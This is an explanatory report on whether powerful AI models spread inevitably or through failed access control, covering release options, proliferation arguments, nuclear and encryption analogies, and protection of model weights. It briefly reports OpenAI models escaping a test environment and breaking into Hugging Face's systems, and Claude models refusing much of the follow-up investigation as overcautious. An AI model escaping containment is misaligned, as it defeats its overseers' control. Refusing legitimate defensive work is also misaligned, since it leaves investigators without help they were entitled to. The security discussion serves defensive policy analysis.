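# Is the Spread of Powerful AI Built into Generative Models, or a Failure of Access Control?

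## How generative models are built, shared and used

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of examples to produce text, code, images or other content. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, as do newer "agents" that write software or search the web for long stretches with little supervision. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet, while others publish the model files for anyone to download. A model that helps a programmer find a security flaw in software can help an intruder find the same flaw, so companies, governments and researchers disagree about how widely the most capable models will spread and how much anyone can do to limit it.

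### From training data to a working model

Most commercial developers keep secret how they build their models. K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, is a useful example because its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), documents nearly every step of the process. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the models in September 2026.

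The largest of the six models consists of about 379 billion numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. The weights start out more or less random, and training improves them. The program predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The team repeated this process over 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. They had to return to an earlier saved state 40 times, mostly because the error had suddenly jumped.

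The team then trained the model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, while extending the length of text it can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000. The final stage took 13.3 days. The team first trained five copies of the model, each on one kind of work, such as searching the web or using software tools. A program scored every attempt, and training strengthened whatever had led to success. The team then merged the five copies by combining their weights, which took minutes, and finished by training the merged model on worked demonstrations. Developers commonly use the final stage to add safeguards too, by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

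All of this takes processing power, which the field calls compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a different large model, describes a plan to use 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days.

Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. The files for the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. To run the model, a user loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, and freely available software computes the output one token at a time. Running a model once takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, but the weights have to fit in memory. Rounding them to fewer digits shrinks the largest K2-Horizon model to about 230 gigabytes and lowers its average score on three standard tests by less than one point. A mid-sized model in the family, rounded in a similar way, generates about 60 tokens a second on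 a desktop Mac, and one of the six models can run on a watch, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. The demonstrations used at the end of K2-Horizon's own training contained roughly 2% as many tokens as its first stage, and an outsider with a narrower aim may need far fewer. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to get much of a large model's ability into a smaller one.

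### From the developer's own machines to a public download

Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, argued in 2023 that developers choose from a gradient of release options, and that "open versus closed" is too crude a description. Solaiman returned to the point in a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. Five positions on that gradient matter most to this report's question.

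A developer can keep a model for internal use. The company's staff run the model, the company's computers record what they do with it, and the company can change the model or switch it off without asking anyone.

A developer can also open a hosted service to selected outsiders, such as auditors, security researchers or a few customers. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and users send requests and get answers over the internet. The developer has to decide whom to trust. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that vetting is difficult, and that a developer who picks a few priority fields in advance may shut out people whose contribution nobody foresaw. Some developers widen access in steps, as OpenAI did with its early model GPT-2 in 2019.

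A hosted service open to everyone gives the public an app and gives programmers an API, an interface through which their own software can send requests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as this whole arrangement, in which a hidden procedure that may include several models and extra processing steps turns input text into output text. The developer controls this procedure and can require an account, limit the number of requests, keep logs, block a user or a whole country, filter inputs and outputs, and replace a faulty model for every user overnight. Solaiman and colleagues mention gaps in this control, including stolen access keys and attacks that extract information about the model. They also warn that honest users may find the model they built on has changed without notice.

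Providers use these powers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rivals' closed models on its own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, and listed the interruptions in the model card for its *Kimi K3*. Safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 diverted 13 of the 80 tasks to a fallback and blocked one more. Ten tasks triggered the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), when Hugging Face investigated, Claude models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The investigators got further with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Brookings uses the incident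 to argue for open-weight models, but it equally shows how much a closed provider decides what its users, good and bad, can do.

The fourth option is to publish the weights, along with enough code and description for anyone to run them. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, a date that the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) confirms, and published the full weights on 27 July. Before the weights were published, Moonshot could have refused any outsider access to K3, but since then it has been able to refuse access only to its own hosted service.

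Moonshot loses its other powers in much the same way. It cannot log what people do with K3 on their own machines. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old files work as well as before. A platform such as Hugging Face can take files down, which makes them harder to find but doesn't remove copies already on other people's disks. A licence can still forbid certain uses, and Moonshot wrote its own for K3, but Solaiman and colleagues note that custom licences are difficult to enforce. They also note that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards. This is also true of closed models when the provider offers fine-tuning as a service, but the provider can then inspect requests or stop offering the service.

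Public weights also let other companies host a model as a business. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology problems, got its GLM-5.2 answers through five such companies, none of them the model's developer. A host can log and refuse requests just as a closed provider can, but it sets its own rules, and a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host.

The most open developers also publish their training data and code. For K2-Horizon, the institute has released 21.6 terabytes of data, 380 intermediate versions of the models, the training logs and 17 collections of code. The data came later than the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the data still missing the day after the launch, but the November report lists it as available. Besides running and adapting the finished model, outsiders can use this material to restart from a version saved before its final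 training, or to learn how to build the next one. Few developers release this much, and their models are not always among the most capable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another such model, states that the model's larger version trails the strongest open-weight models on most measures.

The term "open-source" is used inconsistently. Brookings reserves it for models whose data and training code are public along with the weights, while the Beijing government called K3 open-source based only on its public weights. "Open-weight" is the safer term for any model whose weights anyone may download.

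### Available is not the same as accessible

A public file is useless to someone who cannot run it, so Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (whether the developer has released a component) from accessibility (whether a given person can use it). They break accessibility down along three axes.

Resourcing covers hardware, storage, electricity and the price per request. Technical usability covers what affects whether a person can get the system working: a chat window or an API, ready-made software, the skill to set it up, the ability to fine-tune, and rules on age or country. Utility is how well the model serves a particular person's purpose, which can depend on whether it works in their language, whether it can read images or a document of several hundred pages, and how recent its knowledge is.

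Their comparison of four leading models from early 2025 shows how much availability and accessibility can differ. Anyone willing to accept Meta's licence could download Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding the servers, and somebody who knew how to set them up. By contrast, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's weights, but millions of people with no technical training used the company's models through ChatGPT. In the 2025 talk, Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box, and then who had hosted one themselves. Far fewer people raised their hands for the second question, even though the event was about AI.

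The largest new models have not closed this gap. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, recommends 64 or more accelerators, the chips that run large models, for hosting the model, and offers everyone else a phone app. In practice, most people who use a very large open-weight model do so on someone else's computers. The provider then needs enough chips to serve all those users, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the release.

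Changes that make a system easier to use help everyone, including people who want to misuse it. High running costs keep out academic researchers and some criminals. Support for a less common language opens a model to the people who speak it, in places where the provider may have few staff who can spot abuse. A good chat window lets people use a model without any expertise. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. Solaiman attributes this to how easy the system is for a non-technical person to use, rather than to the underlying model.

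The number of people who use a model is a poor measure of how much control its developer has lost over it. Far fewer people run Llama on their own chips than use ChatGPT, but Meta cannot cut them off, whereas OpenAI can close any ChatGPT account.

### The question

Will almost everyone eventually have access to the abilities of today's most powerful models without needing anyone's permission, whatever companies and governments do?

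One view is that powerful AI spreads because of the nature of the technology. A finished model is a file that can be copied, other people can work out how to build a similar one, and the cost of doing so falls over time. On this view, restrictions can delay the spread but not stop it. The other view is that powerful AI spreads because developers choose to publish weights, companies guard their secrets badly, and governments set few limits on either. On this view, they could all act differently, so people can still decide how far powerful models spread.

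## What the claim means and the argument for it

Both sides talk about powerful AI "spreading", but the word covers three developments that can happen separately. Adoption means that more people use a technology, including through services that can refuse them. Progress at the frontier means that the most capable existing models improve. Proliferation means that more actors can use a given capability without anyone else's permission.

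ChatGPT's rise was almost entirely adoption, whereas Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3 weights was proliferation. A company that trains a better model and keeps it on its own machines advances the frontier without increasing adoption or proliferation.

Nuclear power shows that a technology can be widely adopted without much proliferation. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. The partner countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium, so they get electricity without the means to make a bomb. Similarly, customers of a closed AI service get the model's answers but not its weights.

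Not everyone uses "proliferation" this way. *AI governance challenges part 3*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), defines it as the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through free access, leaks or theft, leading to misuse. Because that definition includes speed, cutting-edge models, several routes and a bad outcome, anyone who accepts it has already settled some of the points in dispute. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, dislikes the word itself. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he points out that people who copy software normally speak of installing or sharing it, while "proliferation" makes them think of nuclear weapons. His complaint about the associations is fair, but the word is still useful if it carries no judgement and covers a clinic running a model on its own server as well as a criminal gang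 doing the same.

### Why misuse depends on a fixed capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, divides policy targets into frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A government with a frontier target cares about the best models at any given time, perhaps because it wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI. It can watch the few projects with the largest clusters of chips and switch to new leaders as they emerge. A government with a fixed-capability target cares about a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

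Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, meaning that the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous stays the same while the rest of the field improves. If a model can exploit the flaws in a power grid's software, it can still do so after a better model comes out, unless somebody has patched the flaws. To prevent misuse, the leading companies would therefore have to keep their newest model secret and also stop everyone else from reaching the level at which the danger began.

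One objection to Toner's argument is that the frontier still matters because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one, for example by developing vaccines against viruses that the older model helped to make. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases. But it depends on people outside the AI companies, since a software fix protects only the machines whose owners install it, and a vaccine takes time to test and produce.

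To show why a fixed capability is so hard to contain, Toner imagines a world in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a bomb requires and how enriched it must be. At first, inspectors could watch for large shipments and large enrichment plants, but later they would have to track small ones. Eventually they would have to scrutinize anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become "more and more invasive—and less and less effective". Toner thinks AI has developed this way, though real nuclear weapons have not. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

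Whether people can control a dangerous technology may therefore depend on technical facts that nobody chose. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that all the planning behind the first atomic bomb would have come to nothing if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Kembery worries that much AI regulation depends on similar luck, because it assumes that dangerous models need huge, expensive clusters that regulators can easily find. Smaller models or training spread over many sites could make that assumption false.

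### Three meanings of "inherent"

Someone who calls the spread of AI inherent in the technology could mean any of three things.

On the necessity reading, no arrangement of laws, companies and technical barriers could keep a capability from reaching almost everyone. On the rising-cost reading, spread is the default. People can resist it, but each year doing so takes more money, gives up more benefits and intrudes further into private life. On the choice reading, spread follows from decisions that people could have made differently. The nature of model files made it possible for Moonshot to publish Kimi K3, but Moonshot's managers still had to decide to do it. This reading leaves the word "inherent" with very little meaning, and in practice it is the position of those who reject the claim.

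The political theorist Langdon Winner drew a similar distinction in a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He argued that some technologies have political effects because of how people designed or arranged them, and that a different design would have had different effects. He called other technologies "inherently political", meaning either that they require a particular social arrangement (the strong version of the claim) or that they are only strongly compatible with one (the weak version). His example of the strong version was the atomic bomb, which in his view requires a centralised chain of command for as long as it exists.

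The claim about AI is roughly the reverse, since it describes a technology that resists central control. Winner was writing about how people organise power rather than how many of them hold a technology, so the essay cannot settle the matter for AI. It does help expose a common mistake, in which people take evidence that generative models spread easily, which supports the weak version, and draw the strong version's conclusion from it.

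The necessity reading is the easiest to refute, because a single workable method of control, however unattractive, would disprove it. Howard seems to hold this reading at first, writing that proliferation is "impossible to control". Yet Howard also writes that bombing data centres and monitoring every computer in the world is "the only way" to achieve the compliance that advocates of licensing want. If that would work, control is possible, but only by means almost nobody would accept. Howard's argument, taken as a whole, supports the rising-cost reading.

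The necessity reading might seem to gain support from a more general idea about technology, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) writes that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He says this could be false if a capability were so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it, or if people never got round to developing a technology that they could have developed. The conjecture also leaves open when capabilities will arrive, since funding one line of research can bring some of them forward.

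Bostrom's conjecture concerns whether anyone obtains a capability, not how many people do. The United States obtained the atomic bomb in 1945, and eight decades later only nine states have nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) attributes this to a robust nonproliferation regime. Someone could therefore accept the conjecture in full and still expect a dangerous AI capability to stay in a few hands for a very long time.

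### Breaches, publication and rebuilding

A failure of access control is the breach of an existing barrier. In February 2023, Meta put up a weak barrier by having researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, according to CFG, users had posted the weights on several websites, in violation of Meta's terms.

CFG lists this beside the case of StyleGAN, a program for generating realistic images that Nvidia made public in 2019. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces turned up later that year. But nobody breached anything to get the program, and Nvidia could have avoided its spread by keeping it private.

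Deliberate publication is therefore neither a failure of access control nor inevitable, and it calls for a different remedy. Better security at Meta might have prevented or delayed the LLaMA leak. But Moonshot chose to release Kimi K3, so only a different decision by the company or a law forbidding the release could have kept it from the public. Governments may have failed by not requiring a barrier, but better security would not make up for the missing rule.

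A capability can also spread when somebody else rebuilds it. A second company can train an equally capable model from scratch without taking anything from the first or breaching its security. The case for inherent spread is strongest here, because the first company's security and restraint have little effect on what the second one does.

Distilling a closed model breaches the access barrier if someone opens false accounts to get around a block, but not if a customer collects the model's answers through ordinary use.

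### Bombs, jet engines, encryption and copied music

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful containment, which has worked partly because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, scholars of technology and defence policy, describe the nonproliferation regime as an export cartel in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium is also hard to hide. For example, the workforce that built the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State reached 45,000.

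The other reason is skill. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a bomb takes knowledge that exists only in people who have done the work. In a newspaper article that year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. They concluded that if every experienced designer died without training a successor, the world would have partly uninvented the bomb.

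Much of their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American design. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who spied for Moscow, and Stalin gave the project his highest priority. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the study, that copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the project, asked for 70 people for the design facility and eventually needed many times that number.

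The British had even better information, because some of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. They took five years, changed the design twice, and filled gaps in the explosive charges with adhesive tape. Pakistan, which US officials believe received a proven Chinese design, reportedly took several years to master the part that compresses the core.

MacKenzie lists several reasons why this record is less decisive than it looks. These countries had to produce their own plutonium or uranium while they worked on the design, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Later programmes could buy equipment that the pioneers had to build. Most new nuclear states also seem to have succeeded with their first test, which would be surprising if the skill were hard to reproduce. Knowing that a bomb was possible helped too. The Soviet team could concentrate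 on plutonium at first because the Americans had shown that it worked.

Model weights are explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge. Spinardi and MacKenzie define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their examples, "written documents or computer files". Weights are also more useful to a thief than Fuchs's diagram was to the Soviet Union, because they are the finished product. Someone who copies the K2-Horizon files has a working model and need not know how the team recovered when training went wrong. Tacit skill matters only for someone who wants to train a comparable model from scratch.

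Jet engines show how much skill can matter even when no rare material is needed. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, recounts that in 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. People expected production to start in about ten years, but the line produced no homegrown engines until 2013. China also had Russian assembly lines, Russian engineers advising in its factories, and trade secrets its agents had stolen. Yet as of about 2022, its engines still lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones. The paper attributes this to a shortage of the know-how that workers gain through apprenticeships and decades of practice, and to dependence on imported machine tools.

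Weapons may even be getting harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that imperial Germany could build a battleship to match Britain's Dreadnought, but modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors on the reason: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A model's weights consist entirely of written-down numbers, so by the same reasoning a thief can steal all of them.

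The chips that train and run models are more like jet engines. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates manufacturing of the most advanced ones, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can control who has enough compute to build the leading models. Horowitz and Kahn are more doubtful. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling, expect Chinese companies to reproduce the technology in time, and note that better algorithms can partly replace better chips. Chips are the one thing AI still depends on that is physical and hard to copy, though neither article treats controlling compute as fully equivalent to controlling uranium.

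Encryption is closer to AI because it is also information. In the 1970s, academics published methods that let two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US government, especially the National Security Agency, wanted legal control over such research, but a committee set up to study the question recommended only that authors volunteer their papers for review. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) calls the attempt at control "a dramatic failure". Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of those methods.

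Export controls worked better, and Diffie and Landau call the policy "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography. The rules treated encryption as a munition, so each foreign sale needed its own licence. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions of every product, so it sold weak encryption to everyone, including Americans.

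Yet in the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann could write PGP, an email security program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge it.

So the export rules held back adoption but did much less to limit proliferation. Most people went without strong encryption, but a determined person could still get it. That is a poor result for preventing misuse, because determined people matter most. The rules still helped eavesdroppers somewhat, since encrypted messages attracted attention while few people sent them.

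The policy also came to cost American companies more. In 1950, they lost little by not exporting because they had few foreign customers, but by the 1990s most of their potential customers were abroad and foreign rivals were ready to supply them. The U.S. government relaxed the rules in 1998 and announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most users after a technical review, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes. New regulations followed in January 2000. Encryption fits the rising-cost reading better than any of the other technologies discussed here.

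*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, an essay by the veteran security engineer Alec Muffett, is a reply to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting weights from theft. Muffett also compares weights to copied music and films and, above all, to the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the code for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored these and secretly passed copies around for about twenty years. Then Linux, a free system that does much the same job, became a credible replacement, and Unix lost most of its market.

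The story supports a different conclusion about securing weights from the one Muffett draws. Linux, which programmers built separately and chose to publish, made the technology available to everyone. The secret copies of Unix did not, because by Muffett's own account people hoarded them, and having one gave a person influence. Better protection of AT&T's code would not have prevented programmers from building and publishing Linux. A twenty-year delay like this one would also be a great success for those who want to contain a dangerous AI capability.

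The comparison with music and films fits closed models even less well. A record company sells a copy to every customer, and any of them can put it on the internet. OpenAI's customers never receive the weights of a closed model, which means far fewer people can leak them. But the comparison fits very well once a developer publishes the weights.

### The argument in five premises

The strongest case for inherent spread combines several of these points. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but it comes to this:

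1. A model's weights are files. People can copy them cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. People can use one model's outputs to train another.
3. A given capability gets cheaper to rebuild over time.
4. Among those able to build a model with that capability, someone will publish it.
5. Nobody can separate a model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones.

Therefore no access control can contain a dangerous capability for long.

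Suppose a company trains a model that can break into a common type of industrial control system. If someone steals the weights and posts them online, the company cannot get them back (premise 1). If the weights stay safe but the company sells access, a competitor can train a model on its answers (premise 2). If the company sells no access either, other developers will reach the same level a few years later for much less money (premise 3). Most may also keep their models closed, but one will publish its weights (premise 4), and premise 1 applies to that model. That developer might try to remove the dangerous skill first, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws is also good at exploiting them (premise 5).

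This argument has a gap, because few individuals have the chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3, even with the weights. For a capability to reach almost everyone, models have to become cheaper to run as well as to build. A supporter can add to premise 3 that running costs will also fall, but that claim needs its own evidence.

"For long" is also vague. Unix stayed partly closed for two decades, while the LLaMA weights stayed within Meta's rules for less than a week. Whether a period is long enough depends on what defenders can do in that time.

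Premise 4 is a prediction about what people will do, while the other premises mostly concern files, training methods and costs. Supporters can make it more plausible by pointing to premise 3, since falling costs increase the number of developers who could publish. If *n* developers decide independently and each has the same chance *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, this is about 41% for five developers, 88% for twenty and over 99% for fifty.

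The argument's weak point is its assumption that developers decide independently. Twenty developers under the same law, or with the same worried insurers, may all make the same decision. The number of countries that would have to agree on a ban might then matter more than the number of companies.

The necessity reading is true only if premise 4 holds without exception, even if every government banned publication, or if costs fall so far that anyone could build the capability at home. Either way, premise 3 must hold with no lower limit on cost, and it must be impossible to withhold the necessary chips. Premise 5 must also hold strictly, because a reliable way to remove dangerous skills would let developers publish everything else. Premise 2 is not essential, because it only speeds up what premise 3 would bring about anyway.

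The rising-cost reading needs only much weaker versions of these premises. Copies must be hard to recall, and a given capability must keep getting cheaper, so that the authorities have more people to watch each year. Premises 4 and 5 need only be true most of the time.

Supporters of the choice reading can accept premises 1 to 3 but dispute premise 4, which they see as a description of what a few companies do now, under laws that allow it. Some would also dispute premise 5, because they think developers could leave the most dangerous knowledge out of a model if they had to.

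### Who accepts the conclusion

Howard is the clearest supporter. For premise 1, he calls models "just a bunch of numbers" that people can copy and pass on for free. For premise 5, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device will never do harm, whether it is a model, a computer or a pen. He also doubts that governments could control compute, because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet and train a model together.

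But Howard's main fear is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He warns that licensing would leave the most powerful models to companies and governments that can afford to train them and to criminals willing to steal them, while everyone else made do with a restricted service. If so, controls would keep the models from nearly everyone except rich organisations and skilled thieves. That is a serious objection to licensing on grounds of power and fairness, but it is not evidence that the models would reach almost everyone whatever governments do.

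Muffett calls the recommended measures "great infosec policy" but agrees that protecting weights is futile, mainly because he expects companies that give their technology away to outcompete those that guard it. This is in effect a defence of premise 4.

Horowitz and Kahn also reject locking the technology down, though in more measured terms. They write in AI Frontiers that export controls give a country "a window of time before competitors catch up", and that the important question is how to use it. Klyman and Piliero think governments can limit who builds a powerful model, but they accept that once one exists, stopping its spread will be "next to impossible due to the nature of software".

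A company that withholds its models can still expect others to match them before long. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a cybersecurity project around Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company cited the rate of AI progress and wrote, "It will not be long before such capabilities proliferate." This is premise 3, and it would apply even if nobody stole the model. Toner takes a similar view but still favours limited delays to give society an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare.

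Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell take the opposite view in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. They argue that limits on access will "probably become increasingly warranted" as models improve. They accept premise 1 and use it to argue for restriction. In their view, a developer should sometimes not publish a model at all, because it cannot undo publication even after serious harm begins, and in extreme cases a government should forbid publication.

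Limits on a model's abilities also hinder people with good intentions, so Anderljung and Hazell prefer later measures where those work, such as stopping the circulation of harmful images or punishing those who make them. They think the case for limiting access is strongest when the possible harm is severe, other measures would not be enough, and the limits can target misuse without blocking much legitimate use. Publishing a model's weights rules out most such limits.

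## Whether model weights can be kept from being copied

The first premise of the argument for inherent spread is that weights are files, which people can copy easily and nobody can take back. Kimi K3 is a hard test of this premise because its file is so large. Moonshot AI publishes the model's 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per weight, or 1.4 terabytes in total. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, partly because the format adds a scaling number for each small block of weights.

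### How long a copy takes

Even a file this big can leave a data centre quickly if nothing slows the transfer. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second moves 1.4 terabytes in about 19 minutes, and the actual download in about 21.

The owner of a closed model can slow the copying of its weights by capping the data that leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that this works against any kind of break-in over the network, because if only 10 gigabytes leave the data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that.

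The table shows how long a thief using the line's full capacity would need to copy K3, or a 230-gigabyte model such as the rounded version of the largest K2-Horizon. The last column roughly estimates how much the cap would limit the business, assuming each customer receives 60 tokens a second at about four bytes a token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 230 GB model | Customers served at once |
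|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours | 5 hours | 50,000 |
| 10 megabits a second | 14 days | 2 days | 5,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 144 days | 3 weeks | 500 |

At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need two weeks to copy the weights and would crowd out every paying customer throughout. A more careful thief who used only a tenth of the bandwidth would need almost five months.

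*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing the cap in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices an attempt to copy the weights. The method depends on the model being much larger than the answers it has to send out, and the standard calls for other controls where it isn't. This is a weakness because if developers fit K3's abilities into a 230-gigabyte model, the same cap will protect it for only about a seventh as long.

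A tight cap also hurts honest customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text usually compresses far more than weights do. It also sketches a more drastic arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, who disagreed about whether output limits are worthwhile. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused almost no inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

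Even so, weights are easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. RAND points out that few jobs require reading the whole file, whereas an engineer can leave with a model's basic design memorized. A later RAND report on protecting research insights found them far harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still leak much of what a rival needs to train a similar model.

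### Why nobody can recall a published copy

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, even on a machine with no internet connection. To undo a release, the developer would have to find and erase every copy, including those kept secret, because anyone with a remaining copy could make as many more as they wanted.

Most security breaches are easier to repair than the theft of a model's weights. When a password leaks, its owner can change it so that the old one stops working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes a breach of this kind at Anthropic in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key that let them use several models, including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach. Because the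 contractors never had the weights, they could not run the models after the key stopped working.

If they had taken the weights, changing the key would have made no difference. They could also have fine-tuned away the model's refusals. RAND leaves published models out of its security advice because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

### The leaks so far

In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked beyond the researchers approved to use it. According to CyberScoop, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies soon circulated as torrents, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link.

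A group at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but held back Alpaca's weights while talking to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked LLaMA model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms.

Meta had relied on every recipient keeping a promise. If a company gives a file to 1,000 people and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 63%.

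RAND counts one known case, and "arguably two", in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly. The known case is LLaMA. The possible second is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has stolen a leading company's weights since then. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which reconstructs a model from its answers. A company that already had the weights of Claude or Gemini would have little reason to do this, so the accusation is weak evidence that these six did not have them.

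A successful theft might never become public, though. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never been revealed.

### Which attackers the companies can stop

Whether a company can protect its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and lists measures for reaching each level. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

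| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
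| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of the weights even while in use |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation from other networks, supervision of everyone with access |

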